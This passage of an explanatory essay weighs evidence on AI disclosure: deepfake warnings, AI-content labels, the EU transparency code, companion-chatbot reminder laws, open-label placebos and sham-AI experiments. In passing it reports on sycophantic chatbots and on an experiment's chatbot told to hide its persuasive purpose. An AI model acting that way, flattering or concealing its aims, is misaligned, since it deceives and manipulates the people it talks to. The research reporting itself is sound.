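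Spearing and colleagues tried to strengthen the warning by making the witness less believable. They gave her an Indian accent in one version and a British accent in another, expecting British viewers to trust the Indian accent less. Viewers instead found the Indian-accented witness more reliable, perhaps because flaws in an artificial voice are easier to hear in a familiar accent.

In the second experiment, with another 1,250 people, a voice-over introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with convictions for fraud. Viewers blamed the politician less when the witness had a bad reputation, but the warning then made less difference, possibly because viewers already trusted the witness less. Together, the warning and the bad reputation only halved the effect the video had when the witness was introduced as a doctor and there was no warning. Attacking the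 speaker's character would also be unfair when a deepfake shows a real person saying things she never said.

An earlier experiment by Spearing's group suggests that a warning is better paired with a correction. On its own, a general warning that generative AI can make mistakes did not reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. But it made a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the article's influence. The warning gives people a reason to doubt the article, and the correction tells them which claim is wrong. The gap theory suggests also telling people what really happened, if anyone knows.

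### Effects on true and unlabelled content

Labels can also change how people judge true content. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight posts about food and health that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Half were true, and half repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Some appeared under red text stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The label lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of the false ones.

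Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made the false posts seem more objective, because people think of machines as unbiased, and made the true posts seem to lack human expertise. A simpler explanation is that the label may have just made readers less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had deliberately chosen true posts that people found believable and false posts that people found fairly unbelievable, so this uncertainty would have pulled ratings of both towards the middle of the scale. The result comes from only eight posts and conflicts with most studies from Western countries, in which labels tend to lower trust in everything. It is a good reason to test labels on true and false content separately, but it isn't enough to show that labels generally make falsehoods more believable.

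In a Western study cited by Lin and Zhang, Altay and Gilardi found that people distrust headlines with an AI label even when the headlines are true or a human wrote them. Readers assumed that AI had done all the work, so a journalist who used it only to tidy a sentence could lose as much credibility as one who had it write the story.

Labelling some content can also lead people to treat unlabelled content as accurate, which is called the implied truth effect. This is partly reasonable. If 20 of every 100 videos are fake and a platform labels 15 of the fakes, only 5 of the remaining 85 (about 6%) are fake, so viewers are right to trust unlabelled videos more than before. But those five may well be the most dangerous, because people who want to deceive have the strongest reason to avoid the label. Spearing and colleagues note other research in which warnings about AI had the opposite effect,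 reducing trust in both true and false information. In their second experiment, viewers who had seen the warning also trusted the voice-over less, although the warning was about the video.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act lets a newspaper publish AI-written text without a label if an editor has reviewed it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to catch errors, since a competent editor does more for accuracy than a label would. But readers who assume that every AI-written article is labelled may wrongly conclude that a person wrote an unlabelled one.

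### Lost trust in people who disclose

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who admit to using AI in their work. Others trusted them less than people who used AI and kept quiet about it. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use. Keeping quiet therefore makes sense only for people who expect to go undetected, and with much AI-assisted text, they probably can.

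Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots sold as much as skilled human staff when they did not reveal that they were machines, but purchases fell by about 80% when they disclosed it at the start of the call. Customers who were told became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less caring. These were early chatbots, and people have since grown far more used to talking to machines, so the drop may well be smaller today.

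A single identity notice changed behaviour very greatly in Luo's study, whereas Gallegos and colleagues found almost no change. This is probably because people were judging different things. A customer on the phone is deciding whether to deal with the caller, so the caller's identity matters, but someone reading a policy argument can judge the argument by itself. It is unclear whether the disclosure protected Luo's customers. It did if it stopped them buying something they didn't need, but not if they hung up on an offer they would gladly have taken from a person.

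The trust penalty is a strong argument for making labels compulsory. If disclosure is voluntary, people who disclose their use of AI lose trust, while those who hide it stay trusted and may gain more trust from the implied truth effect. A legal duty to disclose removes that advantage only if someone can detect the people who ignore the duty. The machine-readable marks could help, because a platform can look for them even when the uploader has declared nothing.

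### The EU's code of practice

The EU has published a code of practice to help companies comply with the marking and labelling duties in Article 50. Independent experts wrote the code and signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that sign get a simpler way to show that they comply with the law.

The code, which the European Commission (2026) released on 10 June, specifies in detail how to make a label noticeable. The label's main element is the capital letters "AI". The label must be recognisable at once, without a click, and stay visible long enough for people to see it. On a video, it must appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that people who join late or see only a clip don't miss it. An audio deepfake must begin with a short spoken disclaimer. Films, satire and other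 creative works can carry the label somewhere less obtrusive, such as the opening credits.

Anyone can use the free EU icons. One reads "AI generated" and another "AI modified", and the code encourages publishers to add what the AI changed, such as a face. This may help with the problem that Altay and Gilardi found, because it lets a publisher show that AI did only part of the work. The Commission tested several designs on people in several member states. People noticed and understood the icons significantly more easily when they included a clear word such as "modified". The tests also covered trust and whether content seemed authentic, but the Commission does not list any test of whether viewers believed what a deepfake showed.

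Under the code, the label is meant to inform people of the content's artificial origin and is "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content". That limit is sensible, because plenty of AI-made content is accurate and a label calling it all unreliable would be false. But it also means the icon gives viewers less information than the warnings in the deepfake experiments did. Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the video was a deepfake, and Spearing and colleagues added that its content was likely to be false. Even these warnings removed only part of the video's effect. The icon will probably do less against a faked confession, though neither team tested it.

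A plain statement of origin is enough for harmless content. A deepfake that accuses a real person needs a label that denies the specific claim, such as "She never said this", and a link to what she did say if there is a record of it. Warning people that an AI adviser is slanted also does more than state the advice's origin, because it gives them a reason to doubt the advice itself. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, suggests that policymakers explore ways to limit the spread of AI-generated content as well as teaching people to judge media. Clark and Lewandowsky think policymakers should also consider removing or banning deepfakes. Removal is a serious step when the detector might be wrong or the video might be satire. It is much easier to justify for a fabricated confession,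 because even a warning that removed five eighths of the effect would leave an innocent person under suspicion.

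## Reminding people who already know they are talking to a machine

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. In its best-known role it imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Someone who typed that she was unhappy might be asked how long she had been unhappy. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

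People credit a program with feelings even when they know it is a program, which researchers call the ELIZA effect. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) argues that the effect is much stronger with AI companions, the chatbots people use as friends, partners or confidants. New York and California now require companies to keep reminding some or all of these users that the companion isn't human. Most people with a companion have known this from the start, whereas viewers of a deepfake often learn something new from its label.

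### Attachment without a mistake

A person can be attached to something without believing anything false about it. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) draws on attachment theory, which holds that people become attached to a partner who seems safe and reliable. A companion chatbot answers at any hour, costs little or nothing and doesn't lose patience. Reminding users that the companion is software doesn't change any of these reasons for attachment, because they are all true.

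Some users notice that they react emotionally to a chatbot even though they know it is a machine. One person quoted in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) knew that she was talking to "a literal robot that doesn't care", but her heart rate still went up. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the posts of a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year. When an update made the companion colder and more distant, the user grieved, despite recognising that it wasn't human.

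"Attachment" is a loose word for these bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful connections with these machines, but the studies did not establish attachment in the strict psychological sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

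Knowing that the listener is a machine can even make people confide more, because a machine won't laugh at them or tell their friends. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathetic. Most did not think the AI shared their feelings or cared about them. They still told it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because it seemed to understand their situation in depth and gave useful help.

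PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a small experiment that found the opposite effect. People revealed more when they were led to think the chatbot was human. Which listener people prefer probably depends a lot on what they have to say. Someone who is ashamed of a debt may prefer to tell a machine, which can't think less of her, while someone who has lost a parent may want to talk to a person who has lost one too.

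### What New York and California require

New York's law requires companion platforms to tell users of all ages, at least every three hours, that the companion isn't a person and "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*).

California's law, passed in October 2025, asks less for adults. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, sets out the main duties:

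- For any user, the operator must give a clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are interacting with AI. By default, it must also interrupt at least every three hours of continuing conversation with a reminder to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.
- Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

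Frei and Sparzynski see a gap in rules like California's for adults. The duty to disclose that a companion is artificial can lapse when this is obvious, which may be when the emotional risk is greatest. But closing that gap would mostly mean telling people what they already know.

The three-hour interval is a bigger weakness. If the operator restarts the clock with each conversation, a girl who talks to her companion for forty minutes every night never sees a reminder, though she may be as attached as someone who talks all afternoon. Users are less likely to start ignoring a reminder that appears every three hours than a coding agent's hundreds of requests.

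A later California bill, AB 1988, relies much less on what the user believes. As introduced in April 2026, it would require operators to detect messages that credibly suggest the user intends to harm themselves or others. After the first such message, the chatbot would have to acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek human support and show a crisis line's contact details. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. The operator could not describe the pause as a punishment.

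A pause works even on someone who knows what the chatbot is, because it stops the conversation whatever the user believes. The danger is that it takes away a source of comfort when the user most needs it, and a slow moderator could leave them with nobody to talk to for hours. During that time the user has to rely on the crisis line, which some people will not call.

### The case against mandatory reminders

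The American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to build in regular reminders, according to The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026). In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders could be useless or harmful. Laestadius works on public health at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo studies media and technology at Michigan State University.

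UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the researchers' reasoning. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know that their companions aren't human and form strong attachments anyway. People also confide in chatbots partly because chatbots aren't human, and confiding is known to make people feel closer. A reminder might therefore deepen the attachment it was meant to prevent. It could also make lonely users feel lonelier, because some take comfort from a companion but are sad that it isn't a person.

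Their opinion article draws on other people's studies, which support some of its claims much better than others. The studies show that knowledge and attachment often go together, but not that knowledge has no effect, because they interviewed only people who had companions and so missed anyone whose knowledge had kept them from getting one. The claim that reminders increase attachment is inferred from two separate findings, one about why people confide and one about what confiding does, and neither came from giving people reminders.

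The two main criticisms are also hard to reconcile. If a reminder can't weaken an attachment because the user already knows the fact, it is hard to see how it could make the user confide more. A reminder could have either effect only by bringing to mind something the user knows but isn't thinking about. This happened in the cigarette trial by Brewer and colleagues, where pictures on packets led more smokers to try to quit without changing their estimates of the risk. But if a reminder can work this way, it might weaken an attachment as easily as strengthen it.

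Their gravest concern is suicide. Campos-Castillo fears that a user who is told that the companion can't be reached in this reality may attempt suicide to join it. She points to the final message of a young person who had expressed a wish to join a chatbot. Such a message shows that the wish exists, but not that a reminder can cause it. Still, the possible harm is so severe that designers should take the concern seriously even on weak evidence.

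By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed laws on chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, accepts that the science is young but argues that the harms already warrant legislation. It says that policy on social media lagged behind the platforms, and that waiting for scientific evidence alone does not produce timely solutions. This is a good argument for acting before more research is done, but it doesn't favour reminders over other measures.

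### What the experiments have measured

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people with an established AI companion to receive periodic reminders or none. The closest experiments test a notice within a single conversation.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people spend eight turns discussing a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some participants saw a banner throughout that read "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw no banner. The banner had no detectable effect on how far the chatbot made people feel understood, accepted and cared for, whether they trusted it, or whether they would use it again. It also did not detectably change how right they thought they had been in the conflict, or whether they meant to apologise or make amends. With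 about 650 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, also found that an AI label did not make a chatbot less persuasive when it argued for a political policy. They randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to see no notice, a prominent AI label or a fuller disclosure. The label appeared on a card before the conversation and on a banner during it. The chatbot raised support for the policy by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 points with it. People felt about equally warm towards the chatbot with or without the label.

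The label gave participants almost no new information. In every group, 98–99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The fuller disclosure also revealed what the chatbot was trying to do, which participants hadn't known. It added the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, and reduced the shift in opinion to 6.3 points.

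Neither experiment settles the dispute over companions. The participants had not used the chatbot before and had only a short conversation with it, so they had no long attachment that a banner could weaken or deepen. A permanent banner is also very different from a message that interrupts a conversation after three hours. Even so, both results make it less likely that simply telling adults they are talking to a machine does much when they already know it.

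Telling people that they are talking to a machine does matter when they might otherwise think it is human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised studies in which 492 people exchanged personal questions and answers with a partner by text. In the more intimate exchanges, an AI partner made people feel closer than a human partner did, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. An honest notice at the start can therefore prevent some of the closeness people feel because they mistake an AI for a human. This is a strong reason to require that first notice, but it is little evidence for repeating it to people who already know.

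### A disclaimer above every chat

A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that he knew there was no person on the other side, and that a message above all his chats reminded him that everything the characters said was made up.

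His case shows that someone can have an intense bond with a chatbot even with a disclaimer always on the screen and the knowledge that he is talking to a machine. It doesn't show that the disclaimer had no effect, because nobody knows how he would have felt without it. Other teenagers saw the same disclaimer, and any who kept their distance because of it would not have ended up in a lawsuit. The case also can't show whether a message that interrupted him would have helped or harmed him. The disclaimer was also unusual because it described the conversation as fiction, and people can care about characters they know are fictional.

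### People who may lose hold of the fact

The argument that users already know is weakest for children. *Transparent robots* (2023) reports an experiment in which 276 children aged 8 to 10 interacted with a robot. The robot told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those children felt less close to it and trusted it less, apparently because they saw it as less human. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with 144 children aged 8 and 9, in which similar information lowered trust but not closeness. The effect on closeness is therefore uncertain, but children seem to learn something from the explanation that most adults would not.

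Older children respond to a chatbot's overall manner. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 two conversations about a student whose group had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot told her, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". In the other, it gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI doesn't have feelings. On average, the adolescents rated their closeness to the warm chatbot at 3.62 out of 5 and to the neutral one at 2.83, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

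The adolescents were only reading someone else's conversation, and the two chatbots differed in much more than the reminder. The adolescents also rated the neutral chatbot as less helpful, with an average of 3.88 compared with 4.29 for the warm one, although Kim and colleagues describe the two ratings as similar. Those who preferred the warm style tended to have poorer relationships with family and friends and more stress and anxiety, so the people most drawn to a chatbot that claims to care may also be the ones most harmed by depending on it.

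The study suggests that before adding any reminder, a designer can stop the chatbot from claiming to care. *Beyond humanism* notes that Replika's website has advertised "The AI companion who cares". A statement every three hours that the companion can't feel emotion competes with that slogan and with every affectionate message in between.

Some adults, such as people with dementia or delusions, may also lose track of the fact that they are talking to a machine. A firm reminder might steady them, or they might work it into a delusion. Designers can't tell which is more likely from evidence gathered from adults who passed a screening survey and answered an online questionnaire.

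An interruption may also help regardless of its wording. A message that covers the screen after three hours gives the user a moment to notice the time, and California's version tells minors to take a break. A trial of reminders should therefore include a group who get an equally long interruption that doesn't mention machines. Otherwise, researchers could attribute a benefit of the pause to the wording.

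### Whom to remind, when and in what words

Everyone should get a clear notice at the start that they are talking to a machine, because the notice is easy to give and Kleinert and colleagues' results suggest that a false belief about this matters. After that, the best reason to remind a user is something the user says or does. A man who asks his companion whether it is human, or who proposes meeting it for coffee, may not firmly believe it is a machine. A chatbot must always answer a direct question about this truthfully. Children should get repeated reminders by default, since they are less likely to know what a chatbot can and can't do. An adult who jokes with her companion about its software updates doesn't need them.

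Deciding when to remind people is harder because experts disagree. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where users are most likely to become attached. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do the most harm to people who have turned to the chatbot out of loneliness, and less in calmer conversations. Until a trial compares the two approaches, the cautious choice is to remind people at the start of a conversation or at a calm point. Someone who has just written that she wants to die needs a way to reach human help, and the reminder can wait unless she is confused about what she is talking to.

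Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result suggests that reminders should tell people something they don't already know. Many users may not realise that their conversations lack the legal protection that a therapist's notes have, or that the company can change the companion's personality overnight. The Reddit user who grieved after an update knew that the companion wasn't human, but might have relied on it less if warned that it could change. Nobody has tested such messages on attached users, and they could also cause distress. One version for a trial might read: "This is an AI. Your chats are not confidential as they would be with a therapist, and an update may change how it talks to you. Is there someone you would like to call?"

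## Checking whether an effect survives full knowledge

The dispute over companion reminders is partly about whether something can keep affecting people who know exactly what it is. Medical researchers have tested this with placebos, which are inactive treatments such as sugar pills. Some patients feel better even with an open-label placebo, which the doctor tells them is inactive. People had widely assumed that a placebo helps only patients who think it may be real medicine.

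### Pills labelled as placebos

Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, tried this with 80 people who had irritable bowel syndrome, a long-term condition that causes abdominal pain and diarrhoea or constipation. A doctor or nurse told each patient that the pills contained no medicine. They then spent about 15 minutes explaining that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body can respond to pills automatically, as Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell, that a positive attitude helps but isn't necessary, and that taking the pills faithfully is critical.

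The patients learned which group they were in only after this. Thirty-seven had been randomly assigned to take home a bottle labelled "placebo pills", with instructions to take two pills twice a day. The other 43 got no pills but had similar appointments with the same friendly staff.

After three weeks, 59% of the patients given pills said they had adequate relief from their symptoms, compared with 35% of those given none. Most of the patients given pills seem to have understood what they were taking. Of the 29 who answered a question about what was in the pills, 22 named an inert substance such as sugar or wrote "nothing", and only one suspected a test medicine.

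The patients had answered advertisements for a "mind-body" study, so they were probably more open to the idea than most people. Those without pills also knew that others were getting them. Nine of the 38 who answered a question about this said they were at least a little disappointed, which may have lowered their ratings and widened the gap between the groups.

Many trials have followed. Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, combined 60 of them, with 4,648 participants. Because the trials measured different things, from back pain to test anxiety, the team converted each result into a standardised effect:

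$$\text{standardised effect}=\frac{\text{average improvement with placebo}-\text{average improvement without}}{\text{standard deviation before treatment}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If it is 20 points on a 100-point pain scale, a standardised effect of 0.35 means that pain fell by 7 points more with the placebo than without it. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

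| Trials or outcomes | Standardised effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| What people reported | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective measurements | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
| With an encouraging rationale | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Without an encouraging rationale | 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.46 |

People who knowingly took a placebo felt somewhat better, but objective measurements, such as blood pressure or reaction time, did not clearly improve. The difference between self-reported and objective outcomes was statistically significant. However, 61 of the 66 objective outcomes came from trials of people without a diagnosed illness, who may have had little room to improve. There is therefore very little evidence on whether open-label placebos change anything physical in patients.

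People with asthma can feel relief without breathing any better than they would untreated, which can be dangerous. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes a trial of 46 patients that Kaptchuk presented there. They reported 45% relief after using a fake inhaler and 21% after no treatment, but the amount of air they could blow out rose by about 7.5% in both cases, compared with 20.1% after a real drug. This was not an open-label trial, because the researchers had not told patients which inhaler was fake.

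### What the doctor's encouragement adds

An encouraging rationale is a talk like the one the irritable bowel patients heard. Placebos had a clear effect when they came with such a rationale, but not when they came without one. However, only eight comparisons, with 423 people, lacked a rationale, and the difference between the two sets of trials was not itself significant. Fendel and colleagues nevertheless write as though the rationale caused the difference.

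Earlier reviews disagree about whether encouragement matters. Buergler, Sezer and colleagues (2023), in *The roles of expectation, comparator, administration route, and population*, concluded that positive expectations were important. Spille, Fendel and colleagues (2023), in *Open-label placebos*, looked only at healthy volunteers and found that more encouraging instructions made no clear difference to how people said they felt. Encouragement plausibly accounts for much of the effect, but the trials haven't settled this.

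The doctors in these trials usually told patients that the pill was inactive and that it might well help them. Both statements can be true, and the second gives patients a reason to expect improvement despite the first. So the trials support only the conclusion that telling people the truth doesn't necessarily cancel an effect when the same conversation also gives them a reason to expect it. They don't show that a notice meant to weaken an expectation would fail.

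Comparing an open-label placebo with no treatment also can't show how much of the effect the disclosure removed. To measure that, researchers have to compare it with a placebo that patients believe may be a real treatment. Buergler and colleagues cite several trials as evidence that the two placebos can have effects of similar size. If that holds up, those patients lost little of the benefit by knowing that the pill was inactive.

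AI companies often combine a disclosure with encouragement. Suppose a tutoring app tells students, "I can make mistakes, but students who use me every day improve fastest." A designer who tests only the warning could conclude that it makes students more careful, even if the full message makes them less careful.

### Why the placebo results may be too good

In an ordinary drug trial, patients don't know whether they have the drug or a placebo, so their hopes affect both groups equally. In an open-label trial, patients know what they're taking. Those who have just heard a kind doctor explain the power of placebos may report an improvement because they think the doctor expects one. This would explain why people's reports improved more than the measurements did.

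Fendel and colleagues relaxed the usual rules for rating risk of bias, because otherwise every trial would have scored badly for the same unavoidable reason. Even then, they rated only two of the 60 trials as low risk.

Seven comparisons partly address this objection. In these, the control group took the same inactive substance, but the researchers gave a technical reason for it and mentioned no benefit, so these people had no reason to feel they had missed out on a treatment. The open-label groups still did better, by 0.50 standard deviations. This makes disappointment a less likely explanation, but politeness remains a possible one because only the open-label groups had heard that they might improve.

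Most of the trials also had fewer than 100 participants, and small trials tend to report larger effects than big ones. Two earlier reviews of trials with patients estimated the effect at 0.88 and 0.72, while Fendel and colleagues, with more trials, estimated it at 0.47. The estimate could well shrink further as larger trials appear. Open-label placebos probably affect how patients say they feel, but the trials fall far short of proving that "knowledge doesn't matter."

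### AI systems that did nothing

Computer scientists have used placebos to test how much people's expectations of AI depend on what it does. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI would watch them through a webcam, gauge their stress, and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. There was no AI, and nothing adapted the puzzles.

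In the second of two experiments, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24 either way. Even after doing the puzzles both ways, they still rated their performance with the AI more highly. In the first experiment, which gave different people different descriptions, the webcam story did not significantly raise expectations, so the effect depends on the set-up.

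Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested whether a bad description would prevent the effect. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. An AI supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress levels, which electrodes on their fingers measured. The researchers told about half the participants that the system was reliable and had improved people's performance. They told the others that it was unreliable and risky, and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. Both groups expected to do better with it.

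People also did slightly better when they thought the AI was on. They took 604 milliseconds to respond instead of 611, and got 90.07% of the letters right instead of 89.35%. Practice made a bigger difference, cutting response times by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves of the experiment. A gain of seven milliseconds would hardly matter in most work, and Kosch and colleagues had found no gain.

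In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave the bad description to 90 people and asked what they expected, without having them do the task. About half could continue only after answering questions about the description correctly. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference, these people rated their expected performance with the AI at 4.59 on average, compared with 5.11 for the others. Making sure people understood the description therefore removed nearly half of their optimism ($0.52/1.11 \approx 0.47$). It also cut the number of extra correct answers they expected from about 20 in 200 to about 3. Kloft and colleagues correctly stress that expectations stayed positive overall, but they stayed as high as they did partly because some people hadn't understood the description.

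Newer evidence suggests that inflated expectations are easier to produce than better performance. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 people clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The researchers presented the same mouse as unassisted, as guided by predictive AI, and as guided by an AI that read the user's pulse and sweat through a sensor. On a seven-point scale, people rated their expected performance at 3.6 with the plain mouse and about 5.6 with either "AI" version. Their speed, accuracy and sense of effort did not detectably change. In interviews, some still described the pointer as "smoother" or "faster", and nobody suspected a trick. With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues found.

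Expectation can do harm even if it leaves performance unchanged. *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes an experiment in which 27 people played a card game with a fake AI device that would supposedly sharpen their minds. The researchers concluded that a strong belief in such a device can change how people make decisions, including how much risk they take. However, they had rigged the game so that players almost never turned over a losing card. In a fair game, players might have learned caution from their losses.

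### Nobody disclosed the sham

All these participants thought, or at least had been led to think, that the AI was real, so the experiments are closer to trials of concealed placebos than of open-label ones. They show that people can keep an expectation despite a bad description and even direct experience, but not that they would keep it after being told there was no AI.

Kloft and colleagues came closest to testing whether the effect survives full knowledge. After the task, they revealed the deception and asked people whether they had believed in the AI. Of the 64 participants, 27 said yes, 27 said partly and 10 said no. The small gain in speed did not vary with their answers. But ten people are far too few to show that disbelief made no difference, and someone who has just learned of a trick may exaggerate how much they suspected it.

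Researchers could easily run a proper open-label version by telling one group beforehand that the AI does nothing, and telling another group the same thing but adding that people often do better when they imagine having help. No published experiment seems to have done this, so nobody yet knows how much of the sham effect a frank disclosure would remove.

A more ordinary problem is that most warnings don't contradict the expectation that an AI will help. A person can accept that an AI makes mistakes and still expect to do better with it than without it, because both are often true. Correcting inflated expectations requires addressing that comparison directly, for example by telling users how much the tool improved people's results in a fair test.

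### Reasons with nothing in them

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but no content. The idea comes from a field experiment with a copying machine, which Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, ran at a university in New York. A researcher asked people at the machine to let her or him go first. Some heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). Silicon Canals gives the share who agreed:

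| Reason | Small favour | Big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

When the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, the favour was small, and the empty reason worked as well as the real one. When the favour was big, the empty reason did not help, which suggests that people listened more carefully when agreeing would take more of their time.

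The experiment's result is less secure than its fame suggests. It had only 120 participants, about 20 for each of the six percentages. By March 2024 it had been cited more than 1,500 times, in many cases without scepticism, according to the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). In a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), how often people agreed depended on the kind of reason they heard, so they must have paid some attention to its content.

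Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to an app that recommended meals. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described what the app calculated and how certain it was. The other ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

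Nobody chose the salad when given no explanation, but four people chose it when given real explanations and four when given empty ones. Trust ratings were also similar for both kinds of explanation, and people found the empty ones about as sufficient as the real ones.

With ten people in each group, chance alone would produce a difference as large as four to none about one time in eleven. One of the supposedly empty explanations also contained a promise that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise rather than to the mere form of a reason.

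Even so, placebic explanations are a more direct test of full knowledge than the sham AI, because nothing about them is hidden. Anyone who stops to think about "because they are necessary for the algorithm" can see that it explains nothing, so the effect, if it is real, depends on people not stopping to think. The copying machine results suggest that people do stop when agreeing takes more effort, but accepting an AI's recommendation usually takes one tap, however serious the consequences. An empty reason might therefore work even when the user has a lot at stake. Eiband and colleagues suggest testing this with high-risk decisions, such as medical ones.

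Developers can avoid the problem with little effort by deleting any explanation that would read the same whatever the AI had recommended. Explanations with real content can also mislead people, but they contain claims a reader can check.

### A test to apply before writing a notice

Before writing a notice, a designer can picture a user who has read it, understood it and believed every word, and ask whether the harm would still happen. The answer depends on what produces the harm:

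- **A false belief.** A man sends money because he thinks the voice on the phone is his daughter's. If he learns in time that an AI cloned her voice, he has no reason to pay. A notice can prevent most of this harm if it reaches him before he pays.
- **An expectation.** An investor takes bigger risks because she expects an AI tool to sharpen her judgment. Telling her that the tool makes mistakes may change little, but figures on how investors fare with and without it might change more.
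- **A habit.** A programmer approves an agent's commands without reading them. He already knows that some could be dangerous, and telling him again won't make him read the fiftieth.
- **A feeling.** A woman stays up until three every night with a companion chatbot because it comforts her, though she knows that it is software.

Designers can easily be wrong when they imagine how full knowledge would change users' behavior, so they should also look at users who already have that knowledge. If experienced users who know a tool's faults make the same mistakes as newcomers, a notice about those faults is unlikely to help much. The comparison has to account for how each group uses the tool, because experienced users may run into more errors if they rely on it more often or for harder work.

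Many harms have more than one cause, so it is useful to measure what proportion of the effect knowledge removes. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, a specific warning removed roughly five eighths of a deepfake's effect. A designer who finds a similar split should keep the notice for the part it can prevent and look for another measure for the rest.

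## Warning people that an AI adviser is biased

A viewer who learns that a video is a deepfake should disregard it, but advice from a biased AI may still be mostly good. People should discount that advice by the right amount, but warnings seldom include the amount. If a bathroom scale is labelled "adds two kilos", its owner can subtract two kilos from the reading, whereas the label "may be inaccurate" gives him no way to work out what he weighs.

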